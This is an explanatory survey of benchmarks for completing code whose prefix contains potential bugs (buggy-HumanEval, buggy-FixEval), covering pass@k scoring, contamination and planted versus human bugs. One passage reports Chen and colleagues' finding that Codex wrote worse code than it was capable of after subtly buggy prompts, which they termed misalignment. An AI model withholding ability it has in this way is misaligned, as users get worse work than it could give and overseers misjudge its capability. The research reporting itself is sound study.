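# Benchmarks for code completion when the surrounding code contains potential bugs

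## What it means to complete code that contains a potential bug

Code completion is the task of continuing a partly written program. Programming editors routinely offer it, and large language models of code can now write the whole remainder of a function rather than the next word or line. Researchers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programming problems with automatic tests. The usual benchmarks give the model either a description alone or bug-free code to continue, but a programmer who asks for a suggestion halfway through a draft may well have already made a mistake.

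Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, built two benchmarks, buggy-HumanEval and buggy-FixEval, to test this kind of completion. Each item includes a description of what a program should do and the program's opening lines, with a small change that breaks the program if the rest of the original code follows. A model writes its own continuation, and tests check whether the completed program works.

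Dinh and colleagues write h for the description, s for the opening lines (the code prefix, or partial code), c for the model's completion and t for the finished program. Then t = s :: c, where the double colon means that c directly follows s. A completion succeeds when t does what h describes.

The problems in the first benchmark come from HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems that Chen, Tworek and colleagues released with OpenAI's code model Codex in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). Each problem has a function header, a docstring (an English description at the top of the function), a correct solution and an average of 7.7 tests. Chen and colleagues wrote the problems by hand because Codex had trained on a large share of the public code on GitHub, which already contained solutions to many existing contest problems. They also ran the generated programs rather than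 comparing their text with the stored solution, because many different programs can do the same job.

### A bug that depends on what comes next

Dinh and colleagues use the HumanEval problem below_zero as their first illustration. The function receives a list of deposits and withdrawals for a bank account that starts empty, and should return True if the balance ever falls below zero and False otherwise.

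A correct solution takes seven lines. After the function header, it sets `balance` to 0 and loops through the list, in which withdrawals are negative numbers. For each operation `op`, the line `balance += op` updates the running total. The next two lines, `if balance < 0:` and `return True`, check the total after every operation and end the function as soon as the account is overdrawn. The last line, `return False`, runs only if the loop reaches the end of the list without an overdraft.

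If the programmer has written the code up to `balance += op`, those lines are the prefix s, and the last three lines are a completion c that works. Changing `+=` to `-=` makes the program subtract each deposit instead of adding it. With the same completion and the input [1, 2], which represents two deposits, `balance` goes from 0 to −1 at the first step. The check `balance < 0` then succeeds, and the function returns True for an account that was never overdrawn.

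Suppose a completion c turns a code prefix s into a program that satisfies a description h. A potential bug is a small edit to s, producing a new prefix s', such that s' followed by c no longer satisfies h. Dinh and colleagues call s the reference prefix and s' the buggy prefix. Under a stricter definition in their appendix, the edit changes a single token (roughly, one word or symbol of code) and is a potential bug if at least one completion that passed the tests after s fails them after s'. They leave out edits that break Python's grammar, which are easier to catch.

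The definition is broader than the everyday sense of "bug". If the programmer had called the variable `total` instead of `balance`, the stored completion would crash because it would still refer to `balance`. The renamed prefix therefore meets the looser version of the definition, though nobody would object to it. Which code counts as the potential bug also depends on the choice of reference. A function that subtracts each operation and then checks whether the result is greater than zero is a correct solution to below_zero. If that function is the reference, `+=` is the potential bug. Dinh and colleagues accept that a reference prefix can itself be buggy relative to some other reference. They assume that the reference is close to the way people prefer to write the program, so a departure from it is probably unwelcome.

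This is why "repair the prefix first, then complete it" is not a well-defined task. A repair tool normally starts with a complete program that gives a wrong answer, and it succeeds when the program gives the right one. But both versions of the unfinished `below_zero`, with the plus sign and with the minus sign, fail the tests because neither returns anything yet. A tool that restored the plus sign would be guessing at the lines to come. The guess would often be right, because the name `balance` and the docstring both suggest addition, but someone who meant to track the size of the overdraft would want to keep the minus sign. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Joint Rewriting and Completion of Code* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up paper, keeps the principle that only a full program can have a bug and treats the prefix as evidence of what the user intends.

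In *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) reach much the same view but start from the bug reports that language models produce after seeing a fragment of a large program. One of their examples is a C function that saves the contents of a field in a record, fills the record with zeros and then returns the first number found through the saved value. The function always returns zero if the field is an array stored inside the record, but may not if the field is a pointer to memory elsewhere, and the fragment omits the definition that would show which it is. Liu and colleagues therefore treat a fragment as a set of possible completions (any missing code around it, not only the lines that follow) and judge a claimed bug relative to the completions one is willing to allow.

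If every completion that compiles is allowed, almost any fragment can be made to misbehave. For example, Liu and colleagues examined an AI-written report of a buffer overflow in cURL, a data-transfer tool. The report was wrong about the real program, but it became true once they supplied a contrived helper function that misstated the length of its own output. The definition of Dinh and colleagues uses a reference solution to narrow the choice of completions, because it fixes one finished program that the author plausibly wanted.

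### Building on the bug, working around it, repairing it

A model that receives below_zero with the minus sign can respond in three relevant ways. The first is to build on the bug by continuing as if the faulty line were right. The usual ending, `if balance < 0: return True`, does this, and the finished program fails.

It can also work around the bug: leave the faulty line in place and write a continuation that makes the whole program correct. After each step the variable now holds exactly the negative of the true balance, so the account is overdrawn precisely when the variable exceeds zero. Reversing one comparison is enough:

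```python
        balance -= op
        if balance > 0:
            return True
    return False
```

The third response is to repair the bug by changing `-=` back to `+=` and then finish as usual, with or without telling the user. Here is how the three programs behave on [1, 2] and on [1, 2, −4, 5], a docstring example in which the balance falls to −1 after the third operation.

| Finished program | [1, 2], should be False | [1, 2, −4, 5], should be True |
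|---|---|---|
| Builds on the bug: `-=`, then `balance < 0` | True | True |
| Works around it: `-=`, then `balance > 0` | False | True |
| Repairs it: `+=`, then `balance < 0` | False | True |

The first program gets the second input right by accident. It stops at the first deposit and returns True, long before the withdrawal that should have triggered that answer. This is one reason to require a program to pass every test instead of giving it credit for each one it passes.

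A model's possible responses depend on the experiment. In naive completion, the simplest set-up, the model only continues the text, so it cannot repair earlier lines. Dinh and colleagues allow repair in their definition of the task. They dropped the requirement that the finished program contain the buggy prefix, because keeping faulty lines can make a correct program "difficult, if not impossible" to reach.

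The difficulty of a workaround depends on where the prefix ends. If the prefix also includes the line `if balance < 0:`, a model can still put a harmless `pass` under it and add the reversed check below, which is clumsy but correct. If the prefix also includes the next line, `return True`, the function gives its wrong answer on [1, 2] at the first step, and nothing added to its body can prevent that. A prefix is recoverable if adding code alone can still produce a correct program. In Python, even the longer prefix can be rescued by a second definition of `below_zero` further down the file, which would replace the first. Dinh and colleagues mention this option, but add that it strays so far from ordinary code that a model is unlikely to produce it without some adaptation.

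Determining how often models respond in each way requires reading their output closely. Test results alone are not enough, since a program may fail whether the completion ignores the bug or contains a faulty workaround.

### Counting the programs that pass

A language model usually samples its output, so the same prompt yields a different program each time. The standard score allows for this. For each prompt, the experimenters draw n programs and count the number c that pass all the tests (this c is a count and has nothing to do with the completion c above). They then estimate the chance that at least one of k programs would pass:

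pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things out of a, so the fraction is the share of possible picks of k programs that contain no correct program. Dinh and colleagues drew n = 100 programs for each prompt. If 3 of them pass, pass@1 is 1 − 97/100, or 3%. For pass@10, the fraction is (90 × 89 × 88) / (100 × 99 × 98), or about 0.727, so pass@10 is about 27%. And pass@100 is 100%, since a pick of all 100 programs includes the 3 correct ones. The more obvious formula for pass@10, 1 − (1 − 0.03)^10, gives about 26%, but Chen and colleagues showed that it is biased and introduced the formula above to replace it.

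The gap between 3% and 27% shows why it matters which k a result uses. A programmer with a test suite can let a machine try ten versions, but someone who accepts a suggestion in an editor sees one version and has no tests for it yet, so pass@1 is the closer match to the situation that motivates these benchmarks. Passing is also only a proxy for correctness, as Dinh and colleagues acknowledge, because a short list of tests can miss a fault.

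A single HumanEval problem can yield many buggy prefixes, depending on which operator is changed and where the code is cut off. One problem accounts for 180 of the 1,896 items in buggy-HumanEval, while several others account for one each. Dinh and colleagues therefore use macro-averaging, which averages the scores within each problem first and then across problems, so that every problem counts equally. For example, if one problem has 180 prefixes that score 2% each and another has a single prefix that scores 40%, pooling all 181 prefixes gives 2.2%, close to the first problem's score, while macro-averaging gives 21%.

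### The score with no partial code at all

A low score after a buggy prefix could mean that the problems are too hard for the model. To check, Dinh and colleagues also deleted the partial code and had each model work from the description. For buggy-HumanEval, they kept the docstring and function header and removed everything below. This procedure, which they call removal-then-completion, gives the no-code baseline.

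A buggy prefix takes away no information about the task, because the description is still in the prompt. Dinh and colleagues say a good model should use the partial code as a hint and "at worst, discard it", so that it scores no lower than it would without the code. All the models they tested scored lower with the buggy prefix. CodeGen-2B, an openly released code model, passed 9.3% of the time on buggy-HumanEval without partial code and 3.1% with the buggy prefix.

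Wang and colleagues give a small example of this from the same model. Given only the description of `below_zero`, CodeGen-2B wrote a correct function. When the prefix contained the minus sign and ended just after `if balance < 0:`, the model wrote a continuation that returns False at the first deposit and so misses the later overdraft in [1, 2, −4, 5]. But the correct version called the function `neg_balance` and its argument `ops`, which were not the user's names, so discarding the partial code lost useful information along with the potential bug.

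Chen and colleagues found a similar gap in 2021, when Codex wrote worse code after prompts with subtle bugs than it was capable of writing. They called this misalignment. In their informal definition, a system is misaligned if it is "capable" of a task we want done but "chooses" not to do it. They also considered whether Codex did worse only because the input was unfamiliar, but thought this unlikely to be a large factor because GitHub contains plenty of poor code.

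In the 2023 benchmarks, a model using naive completion cannot really discard the prefix, because the faulty lines stay in the program that the tests run. If no continuation can make the program correct, even a perfect programmer limited to adding lines would score zero, and the shortfall reflects the rules of the exercise. The comparison with the no-code baseline is therefore good evidence of unused ability only where a correct continuation exists. Even then, the model must work around the bug rather than just recall the usual solution, although in below_zero, where the prefix ends straight after the changed line, it only has to reverse one comparison sign.

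A looser parallel is a test of newer models that were free to change the faulty code. In *Large Language Models for Programming*, Stoica, Rebedea and Mihaescu (2026) gave three OpenAI models of the GPT-5 family rejected submissions to Codeforces, a programming-contest site, and compared their repairs with solutions that the same models wrote from scratch. The models usually solved more problems from scratch. Where the programmer's own fix had left 80% to 90% of the code unchanged, GPT-5.1 solved 98% from scratch and 86% by repair. Where the fix was smaller still, it solved slightly more by repair, 95% against 93%. However, the submissions were complete programs, and the repair prompt told the model to change as few lines as possible and warned that it would lose points for each one. That instruction may partly explain the lower scores for repair, since a second prompt with even stricter rules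 about preserving the code usually reduced the share of problems solved further.

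## Buggy-HumanEval, built by reversing one operator

Dinh and colleagues inserted the potential bugs automatically in the first of their two benchmarks. They took the correct solution that comes with each HumanEval problem, reversed one operator and cut the program off somewhere after the change.

### From a correct solution to a buggy prefix

Dinh and colleagues first parsed the solution with `ast`, a standard Python library that turns code into a tree of its parts. The tree separates operators from characters that only look like them, such as the minus sign in a negative number. They considered three classes of operator and replaced each operator they found, one at a time, with its "semantic opposite".

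| Class | Pairs (each operator becomes the other) |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | `+` and `-`; `*` and `/` |
| Assignment with arithmetic | `+=` and `-=`; `*=` and `/=` |
| Comparison | `==` and `!=`; `<` and `>=`; `>` and `<=` |

The opposite of a comparison is its logical negation, so `<` becomes `>=`, not `>`. Buggy-HumanEval does not reverse operators with no clear opposite, such as the remainder operator `%`, whose opposite could equally be whole-number division or multiplication.

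Next they ran the altered solution on the problem's tests and kept the change only if at least one test failed. In early trials they found five problems where the solution still passed after they changed its first eligible operator. They say this happens either because the altered program is still correct or because the tests are too weak to show that it is wrong.

HumanEval/18 is an example of the first. The function counts how often one string occurs in another, and a minus sign in its solution sets where the search stops. With a plus sign, the search merely runs past the end of the string, where it finds nothing. HumanEval/40, which asks whether three distinct elements of a list add up to zero, is an example of the second. Changing its first plus sign to a minus lets the program use the same element twice, so it wrongly accepts the list [1, −2, 10] (1 + 1 − 2 = 0), but none of the tests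 catches this. Checking that a test fails keeps such changes out of the benchmark, but it does not stop a model's faulty completion from passing the same weak tests later, which would slightly inflate its score.

The last step cuts the altered solution into prefixes. If the solution has L lines and the changed operator is on line l, this step makes one item for each i from l to L − 1. The item's buggy prefix is the function header, the docstring and the first i lines of the altered solution. Its reference prefix is the same text with the original operator.

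Dinh and colleagues illustrate this with HumanEval/0, a function called `has_close_elements`. It checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The solution loops over all pairs, and its third line, `if idx != idx2:`, prevents it from comparing a number with itself. Reversing that operator and cutting after the fourth line gives a prefix that consists of the header, the docstring, the openings of the two loops and these two lines:

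```python
            if idx == idx2:
                distance = abs(elem - elem2)
```

The original ending returns True if `distance` is below the threshold for any pair of numbers, and False if the loops finish without finding such a pair. After the change, the program compares each number only with itself, so the distance is always zero. For the list [1.0, 2.0, 3.0] and a threshold of 0.5, the right answer is False, but the program returns True at the first number.

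Cutting two lines further down produces another item, whose prefix ends with `return True`. With any positive threshold, that function returns True for every non-empty list, and no later line in its body can prevent this. The prefixes from the three earlier cuts can all still be completed correctly. The construction checks only that the original ending fails, so buggy-HumanEval includes both prefixes that a different ending could rescue and prefixes that no ending could.

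### 1,896 items from 107 problems

The procedure produced 1,896 items, spread very unevenly across the problems. An operator on line l yields L − l items, so a long solution with many operators near the top yields the most. HumanEval/81, which converts grade averages into letter grades, yields 180 items, the most of any problem. Its 29-line solution has a chain of 12 comparisons. The first, on line 3, yields 26 items, the next 24, and so on down to 4 for the last.

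Dinh and colleagues list the number of items from each problem. HumanEval/140 supplies 174 and HumanEval/129 supplies 133. These two and HumanEval/81 are the three largest problems, and together they make up about 26% of the benchmark. Thirteen problems supply one item each. The median is 11, and `has_close_elements` supplies nine, of which four come from reversing `!=`, three from the minus sign and two from `<`. Macro-averaging weights the 107 problems equally, so the three largest account for just under 3% of the final score.

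Buggy-HumanEval leaves out the other 57 HumanEval problems. Some have no suitable operator, and others are too short, because a one-line solution leaves nothing to complete once the prefix includes that line. Solutions to the 107 selected problems average 8.2 lines, compared with 2.9 for the rest. Because the selected problems have longer solutions, a model's score on them without partial code is not comparable with the score usually published for all of HumanEval.

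### The scores

Dinh and colleagues tested two families of openly released models, CodeGen from Salesforce and InCoder from Meta. The number in each model's name is its parameter count, in millions (M) or billions (B). Parameters are the values adjusted during training. They sampled with the settings that had worked best for each family in earlier work. The temperature was 0.6 for CodeGen and 0.2 for InCoder, with a cut-off for InCoder that excludes the least likely tokens. A higher temperature makes the output more varied. They generated 100 programs for each prefix, so a full run on the buggy prefixes produces 189,600 programs per model.

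The table gives pass@1 for naive completion after each kind of prefix, together with the no-code baseline. The last column is the buggy-prefix score divided by the reference-prefix score.

| Model | Reference prefix | Buggy prefix | No partial code | Share of reference score that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-350M | 43.0% | 0.7% | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| CodeGen-2B | 54.9% | 3.1% | 9.3% | 5.6% |
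| CodeGen-16B | 68.9% | 4.4% | 20.2% | 6.4% |
| InCoder-1B | 41.1% | 0.5% | 3.9% | 1.2% |
| InCoder-6B | 50.6% | 1.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |

The CodeGen-16B scores come from the paper's appendix.

CodeGen-2B does worse with partial code that contains one reversed operator than with no partial code at all. It scores 9.3% without partial code and 54.9% when the partial code is correct. That increase is unsurprising, since the partial code often contains most of the solution. With one operator reversed, the score falls to 3.1%.

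In the abstract, Dinh and colleagues write that the pass rates of CodeGen-2B "drop more than 50%" when the context contains one potential bug. They mean percentage points. The pass rate falls from 54.9% to 3.1%, a drop of 51.8 points, or about 94% of the original score. A quick reader could underestimate the loss by thinking that the score only halves, to about 27%.

Larger models scored higher in every column, but they gained much less after a buggy prefix. From CodeGen-350M to CodeGen-16B, which has over 40 times as many parameters, the score rose by 25.9 points after a reference prefix, 15.5 points without partial code, and only 3.7 points after a buggy prefix. Keeping the faulty code instead of deleting it therefore lowered the score more as model size grew, from 4.0 points for the smallest CodeGen model to 6.2 and then 15.8 for the largest. InCoder shows the same pattern over a smaller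 range, with a drop of 3.4 points at 1B and 5.9 at 6B.

The share of the reference score that survives rises with size in both families, so scale made some difference. But going from 2B to 16B raised that share by less than one percentage point, while the no-code score more than doubled. Within this range, extra size mostly helped the models write programs from scratch. However, five models from two families are weak evidence for a general law, and unrecoverable prefixes lower the buggy-prefix score of a model of any size.

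### One kind of bug in short functions

Reversing one operator makes each pair of prefixes identical except for one symbol, so the drop in score must come from that symbol and not from a difference in style, length or difficulty. But this tests only one kind of mistake. Programmers also forget conditions, use the wrong variable or start a count from the wrong number, and a model might handle those mistakes better or worse than a reversed operator. The code that Wang and colleagues released in 2024 can insert a bug in seven ways, which include changing an operator, changing a number, renaming a variable, removing a condition or a whole branch, and turning a `while` loop into a single `if`.

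The programs are also short, with a median length of 214 tokens and a maximum of 617. *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (2024) describes HumanEval and similar sets as short and mostly simple, well below the level of programming competitions. Each function stands alone, and its docstring specifies what it should do, often with worked examples. Programmers working on real projects seldom give a model such a complete specification. The docstring makes the potential bug in buggy-HumanEval unusually easy to detect, since the model can compare the code with it. However, a seven-line function has few places to compensate for the bug, and a single comparison can determine all of its outputs.

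### Solutions in the training data

HumanEval, one of the most widely reported code benchmarks, has been public since 2021, along with its solutions. A model's training data may include those solutions, which researchers call contamination. Contamination inflates scores on most benchmarks, but on buggy-HumanEval its effect depends on which parts of the code the model can change.

In naive completion, a model that has memorised a solution can recite its ending. That ending passes after the reference prefix but fails after the buggy one, because Dinh and colleagues kept only changes that make the original ending fail. Memorisation therefore raises the reference score and the no-code score without helping after a buggy prefix. It could even hurt there, if the model recites the stored ending when it might otherwise have found a workaround. Some of the measured drop could in principle come from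 recitation rather than an inability to cope with faulty code.

The best evidence on models of that generation comes from Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*. They searched two large public collections of training text, the Pile and the Stack, for code resembling the HumanEval solutions. They gave each candidate two scores from 0 to 100, one for similarity of text and one for similarity of program structure, and took the higher. They found a perfect match for 12.2% of the solutions in the Pile and 18.9% in the Stack, although the makers of the Stack had tried to filter HumanEval out.

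CodeGen-NL, the version of CodeGen that precedes its extra training on code, was trained on the Pile. CodeGen-NL-16B solved 60.0% of the 20 HumanEval problems with a perfect match in the Pile and 8.3% of the others. Those 20 problems may be easier. Riddell and colleagues could test that explanation on MBPP, another set of short Python problems, by looking at problems whose solutions occur in the Stack, on which CodeGen-NL did not train. The model scored 11.5% on those problems and 19.6% on MBPP overall, so they were not easier for a model that had not seen them. The same comparison would not be as clean on HumanEval, because 16 of the 20 problems have matches in both collections.

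The structural score that Riddell and colleagues use for matching can ignore which comparison a program makes, a weakness directly relevant to buggy-HumanEval. In one of their examples, a function that counts the numbers satisfying `<= 0` gets a perfect 100 against a reference that counts those satisfying `>= 0`. Some of the "seen" solutions may therefore be programs with the opposite operator or a different purpose. They also missed some solutions that were in the collections, because they searched only parts of them and looked for only one solution per problem.

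A rough calculation shows that the matches in the Pile cannot explain the 2023 result. Suppose that all 20 matched problems are among the 107 in buggy-HumanEval, and that CodeGen-2B solved all of them after the reference prefix and none after the buggy prefix. Its average on the remaining 87 problems would then be 44.5% with the reference prefix and 3.8% with the buggy one. The relative loss would still be over 90%, even though these assumptions maximize the apparent effect of contamination. The calculation leaves out the code from CodeGen's later training, which outsiders cannot search because Salesforce did not release it.

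The problem is more serious for newer models. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), Qin, Xie and colleagues tested four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. They gave each model a few solved examples and one HumanEval problem, then let it keep writing after it answered. Some models went on to write out other problems from the test set. Qin and colleagues counted a problem as leaked only if the output reproduced its complete description and reference solution exactly, apart from capitalization and spacing.

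By that standard, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base 73.8%, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base 9.1%, and Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base 6.7%. In one problem, ERNIE and MiMo copied the misspelling "examble" from the original. A model is unlikely to produce such text without having trained on it. A low figure is weaker evidence that a model did not train on the problems, because it may have seen a problem without writing it out in this test.

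Qin and colleagues also recalculated the HumanEval scores with every leaked problem marked wrong, and ERNIE fell from 100% to 3.66%. Its original score therefore gives almost no information about how it would do on unseen problems. The lower score may understate its ability, since ERNIE might well have solved many of the leaked problems unaided. A smaller experiment suggests that repetition increases the effect of contamination. In *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026), a measure of contamination's effect on LLaMA-3-8B-instruct's HumanEval pass@1 rose from 0.13 when the test material occurred once to 0.36 when it occurred five times.

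Neither experiment used buggy prefixes, so the size of the effect on buggy-HumanEval can only be inferred, though its direction is easier to predict. If a newer model can only add lines, memorised endings could make it look worse at handling a potential bug than it is. If it can also rewrite the earlier lines, it can restore `idx != idx2` by reproducing `has_close_elements` from memory, and this will count as a successful repair whether or not the model detected the bug.

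## Buggy-FixEval, built from programmers' rejected submissions

The reversed operators that Dinh and colleagues planted may not resemble the mistakes programmers make. Their second benchmark, buggy-FixEval, uses mistakes that people made on their own. Programming-contest sites hold many of these, and users often follow a faulty submission with a corrected one.

### Submissions, verdicts and tests

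*CodeNet* (Puri, Kung and colleagues, 2021) contains 13.9 million submissions to 4,053 problems from two online judges, AIZU and AtCoder, which run each submission on a set of tests and return a verdict. About 54% of the submissions passed and about 30% gave a wrong answer. The others failed in other ways, such as running too long or using too much memory. CodeNet records the verdict, submission time and an anonymous user number for every submission, so a researcher can follow one person's attempts at a problem in order.

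*FixEval* (Haque, Ahmad and colleagues, 2022) turns the Java and Python programs in this collection into a benchmark for program repair. It treats a user's successive attempts at one problem as a "submission path" and pairs each rejected program in the path with the accepted one. For example, a path with two wrong answers, then a program that is too slow, then an accepted program yields three pairs.

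Haque and colleagues also added the tests that AtCoder's problem setters had written. The test portion of the dataset has an average of 25 tests per problem, compared with 7.7 in HumanEval. The tests compare a program's printed output with a stored answer, so they dropped problems for which many different outputs are correct.

### From a pair of programs to one item

Dinh and colleagues looked for pairs of programs by the same user, one rejected and a later one accepted. They cut both programs in half. The first half of the accepted program is the reference prefix, and the first half of the rejected program is the buggy prefix. The problem statement is the description.

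Buggy-FixEval includes only pairs of programs that meet three conditions. Both programs must be written for a problem labelled A, the easiest level on AtCoder's scale of A to E. They must be less than 20 characters apart in edit distance, which is the fewest single characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. Neither program may contain syntax errors.

Each restriction makes the scores easier to interpret. On a hard problem, a model may fail whatever the prefix contains, and Haque and colleagues found that their repair model solved fewer Java problems as the difficulty label rose from A to E. The limit on edit distance excludes submissions from users who abandoned their first approach and started again, since the halves of two unrelated programs would not correspond. But it also excludes mistakes that needed long corrections, so buggy-FixEval contains only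 small human errors.

These rules produced 492 pairs from 94 problems. Dinh and colleagues then removed 26, 33 and 141 pairs for three reasons, leaving 292. Buggy-HumanEval has more than six times as many items, but many of them differ only in where the code stops.

The source of the pairs also affects which mistakes appear. People submit a program when they think it is finished, so these are bugs they missed in whatever checking they did. A programmer who asks for a completion halfway through a draft may have made cruder mistakes that they would soon have noticed.

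### A letter compared with the wrong thing

One of the contest problems asks for the plural of a noun in an invented language. A noun that ends in s takes "es", and any other noun takes "s". In one rejected submission, the programmer stored the noun in a variable called `s` and then compared a letter with that variable instead of with the string `"s"`. A short program with this mistake looks like this:

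```python
s = input()
if s[-1] == s:
    print(s + "es")
else:
    print(s + "s")
```

The expression `s[-1]` is the last letter of the noun. For "bus", the program compares the letter "s" with the whole word, finds them different and prints "buss" instead of "buses". For "apple", it makes the same faulty comparison but prints the correct plural, "apples". The condition is true only for one-letter nouns. Adding the two missing quotation marks fixes the program, so the edit distance is 2.

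Python raises no error on the faulty line, because comparing two strings is legal. The line also looks almost the same as the correct one. Reversing an operator could not produce this bug, because the mistake is in the value beside the operator.

If the prefix ends after the second line, a model can still work around the bug with a `pass`, as in `below_zero`, and then write the whole test again correctly:

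```python
s = input()
if s[-1] == s:
    pass
if s[-1] == "s":
    print(s + "es")
else:
    print(s + "s")
```

Suppose instead that the prefix also includes `print(s + "es")`. The model can add an `elif` branch with the correct comparison, which handles every noun of two or more letters. For the one-letter noun "a", however, the program has already printed "aes", but the correct answer is "as". The finished program can then pass only if no test uses such a noun.

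### Prefixes that print a wrong answer

This problem is more serious in buggy-FixEval than in buggy-HumanEval, where a second definition can replace a faulty function. Contest programs print their answers, and printed output cannot be undone, so if the first half of a program prints a wrong answer on some test, no continuation can pass.

Dinh and colleagues kept unrecoverable prefixes in the dataset. Their definition of the task allows repair, and they also used the dataset to score methods that change the earlier lines. Programmers who make this kind of mistake need help with it too. But these prefixes limit the score that naive completion can reach. If they carry 30% of the benchmark's weight, the maximum is 70%. The reference-prefix and no-code scores don't have this limit.

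### The scores

Dinh and colleagues tested the same five models as on buggy-HumanEval. The table gives the same measures, and its last column shows the surviving share from buggy-HumanEval for comparison.

| Model | Reference prefix | Buggy prefix | No partial code | Surviving share | Surviving share, reversed operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-350M | 27.6% | 2.4% | 3.3% | 8.7% | 1.6% |
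| CodeGen-2B | 37.8% | 4.3% | 8.6% | 11.4% | 5.6% |
| CodeGen-16B | 49.4% | 8.0% | 17.6% | 16.2% | 6.4% |
| InCoder-1B | 24.1% | 1.2% | 2.9% | 5.0% | 1.2% |
| InCoder-6B | 32.3% | 1.8% | 6.4% | 5.6% | 2.0% |

All five models lost more than 80% of their reference score, and all five did worse with the buggy prefix than with no partial code. So the large drops seen on buggy-HumanEval are not limited to reversed operators. For CodeGen-350M, the gap between the buggy prefix and the no-code baseline is only 0.9 points. With at most 94 equally weighted problems, each problem is worth at least 1.1 points, so this gap could easily be chance. CodeGen-16B's gap of 9.6 points is much less likely to be chance.

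Unrecoverable prefixes could explain some of these gaps. CodeGen-2B scored 4.3% after a buggy prefix, half its score with no partial code. It would get the same 4.3% if half of the prefixes were unrecoverable and it passed 8.6% of the time on the rest, the same rate as with no partial code. The drop from the reference score is much harder to explain this way, because about 89% of the prefixes would have to be unrecoverable for CodeGen-2B.

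The surviving share is between two and about five times as high as with the reversed operators in buggy-HumanEval. This may not mean that models cope better with human mistakes than with planted ones, because the benchmarks also use different problems and cut the code at different points. A prefix in buggy-HumanEval can run to the second-last line of the solution, while one in buggy-FixEval leaves half the program unwritten, which gives a model more room for a workaround. Buggy-FixEval's larger number of tests should lower the surviving share, since a faulty program is less likely to pass them all.

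Model size also made more difference here. From CodeGen-2B to CodeGen-16B, the surviving share rose by 4.8 points, compared with 0.8 points with reversed operators. The largest model still failed 92% of the time after a buggy prefix.

### Planted bugs and human mistakes

A programmer's mistake can involve more than one symbol. Someone who misunderstands a problem may get both a condition and a calculation wrong, and the two errors may only make sense together. People also tidy their code while they correct it, so the difference between a rejected program and an accepted one can include harmless edits as well as the correction. Buggy-FixEval is therefore closer to real drafts than buggy-HumanEval, but the cause of any single failure is harder to identify.

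The origin of a bug can change a model's score a great deal, even on the same problems. Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, gave newer models 127 Python tasks, each with faulty programs from four sources, and asked for a complete corrected program. Without test output, GPT-5.2 repaired 67.7% of the programs in which human annotators had planted bugs, 36.2% of those that annotators had edited from a model's failed attempt, and under 20% of the unedited failed attempts by two smaller models. It solved 46.5% of the same tasks from scratch, so being given a faulty program could raise or lower its score, depending on the program's source.

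However, the comparison between human and machine mistakes is confounded. The annotators made one to four small edits to correct solutions on request, so their bugs were also planted. The failed attempts came from models that were trying to solve the task, and such programs can be wrong throughout. Part of the gap probably reflects how far each program was from a correct one. Buggy-FixEval combines unintentional mistakes with a short distance to the correct program, which none of the four sources in this experiment quite matches.

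*RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested twelve language models on reviewing hardware-design code, using the same designs with different kinds of bugs. The models missed 28 of 504 bugs that language models had introduced while writing code, but only 9 of 504 bugs made by changing a single operator. This is probably because a changed operator stands out in otherwise correct code, while a model's own bug is part of code written to look right. These bugs were machine errors rather than human ones, and spotting a bug is a different task from completing code around it. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that reversed operators can stand in for bugs in general.

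Asking a language model to plant the bugs does not necessarily make them more natural. In *Diff-Based Code Corruption Using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking*, Szalontai, Verebics and colleagues (2026) examined DebugBench, a repair benchmark whose makers had used GPT-4 to insert bugs into correct programs. Some of the resulting programs contain text that mentions the bug, such as a comment that reads "Here is the bug" and a variable holding a string that begins "bug introduction". Python cannot parse 832 of the 1,414 Python programs. This is partly deliberate, because DebugBench includes bug categories such as missing colons and unclosed strings, but an ordinary editor catches those errors at once.

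Szalontai and colleagues tried to do better by training a model on human mistakes, taken from CodeNet in much the same way as Dinh and colleagues had done. They paired accepted programs with wrong answers by the same user to the same problem, and kept 10,310 pairs with small differences. They then trained WizardCoder-13B-Python, an openly released code model, to read a correct program and write the lines to delete and insert. In earlier attempts, a model had to write out the whole faulty program and often returned the original unchanged.

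MegaBugFix is a repair benchmark of 12,629 faulty programs. It was built by applying a trained model ten times to each of 3,438 correct programs and discarding results that did not parse, passed every test, duplicated another result or changed the original program too much. The 13 open models tested scored lower on MegaBugFix than on older repair benchmarks.

Szalontai and colleagues also trained four small models on the faulty programs, because a harder benchmark is not necessarily more realistic. All four became better at repairing bugs in two other benchmarks. This is useful evidence that the models learned something general from the bugs, but it does not establish that the bugs resemble everyday mistakes, because one of those benchmarks consists of altered HumanEval solutions. The training pairs also exclude cases where the programmer had only forgotten a line, since Szalontai and colleagues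 kept a pair only if the change both deleted and inserted lines.

People cannot always tell planted bugs from real ones. In *SWE-Synth* (2025), 11 people with Python experience labelled bugs as real or synthetic and were right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators took 164 of 196 machine-made student errors for human work and rated the machine's errors as more plausible than the students' own. But the machine's errors were mostly clean, single mistakes, 68% of them faulty conditions and boundaries, while real students' errors were messier and more varied. Each bug in a set can therefore be convincing even if the set poorly represents the mistakes people make. Automatic tests cannot correct this because, as Choi and colleagues note, they verify that an edit breaks the program but not that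 anyone would make it.

Buggy-FixEval avoids this difficulty because its mistakes came from people, but they were solving contest problems. Puri and colleagues describe the programs in CodeNet as solutions to high-school and beginning-college problems, and warn that the collection does not suit anyone who wants business software or advanced designs. Each program is a single file, usually with one function, that reads input and prints an answer. Haque and colleagues also say that contests do not exactly reflect professional programming, although the time and memory limits reward efficient code. In a larger project, a mistake might involve a function in another file or a misunderstanding of what a library does.

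## What models write after a planted bug

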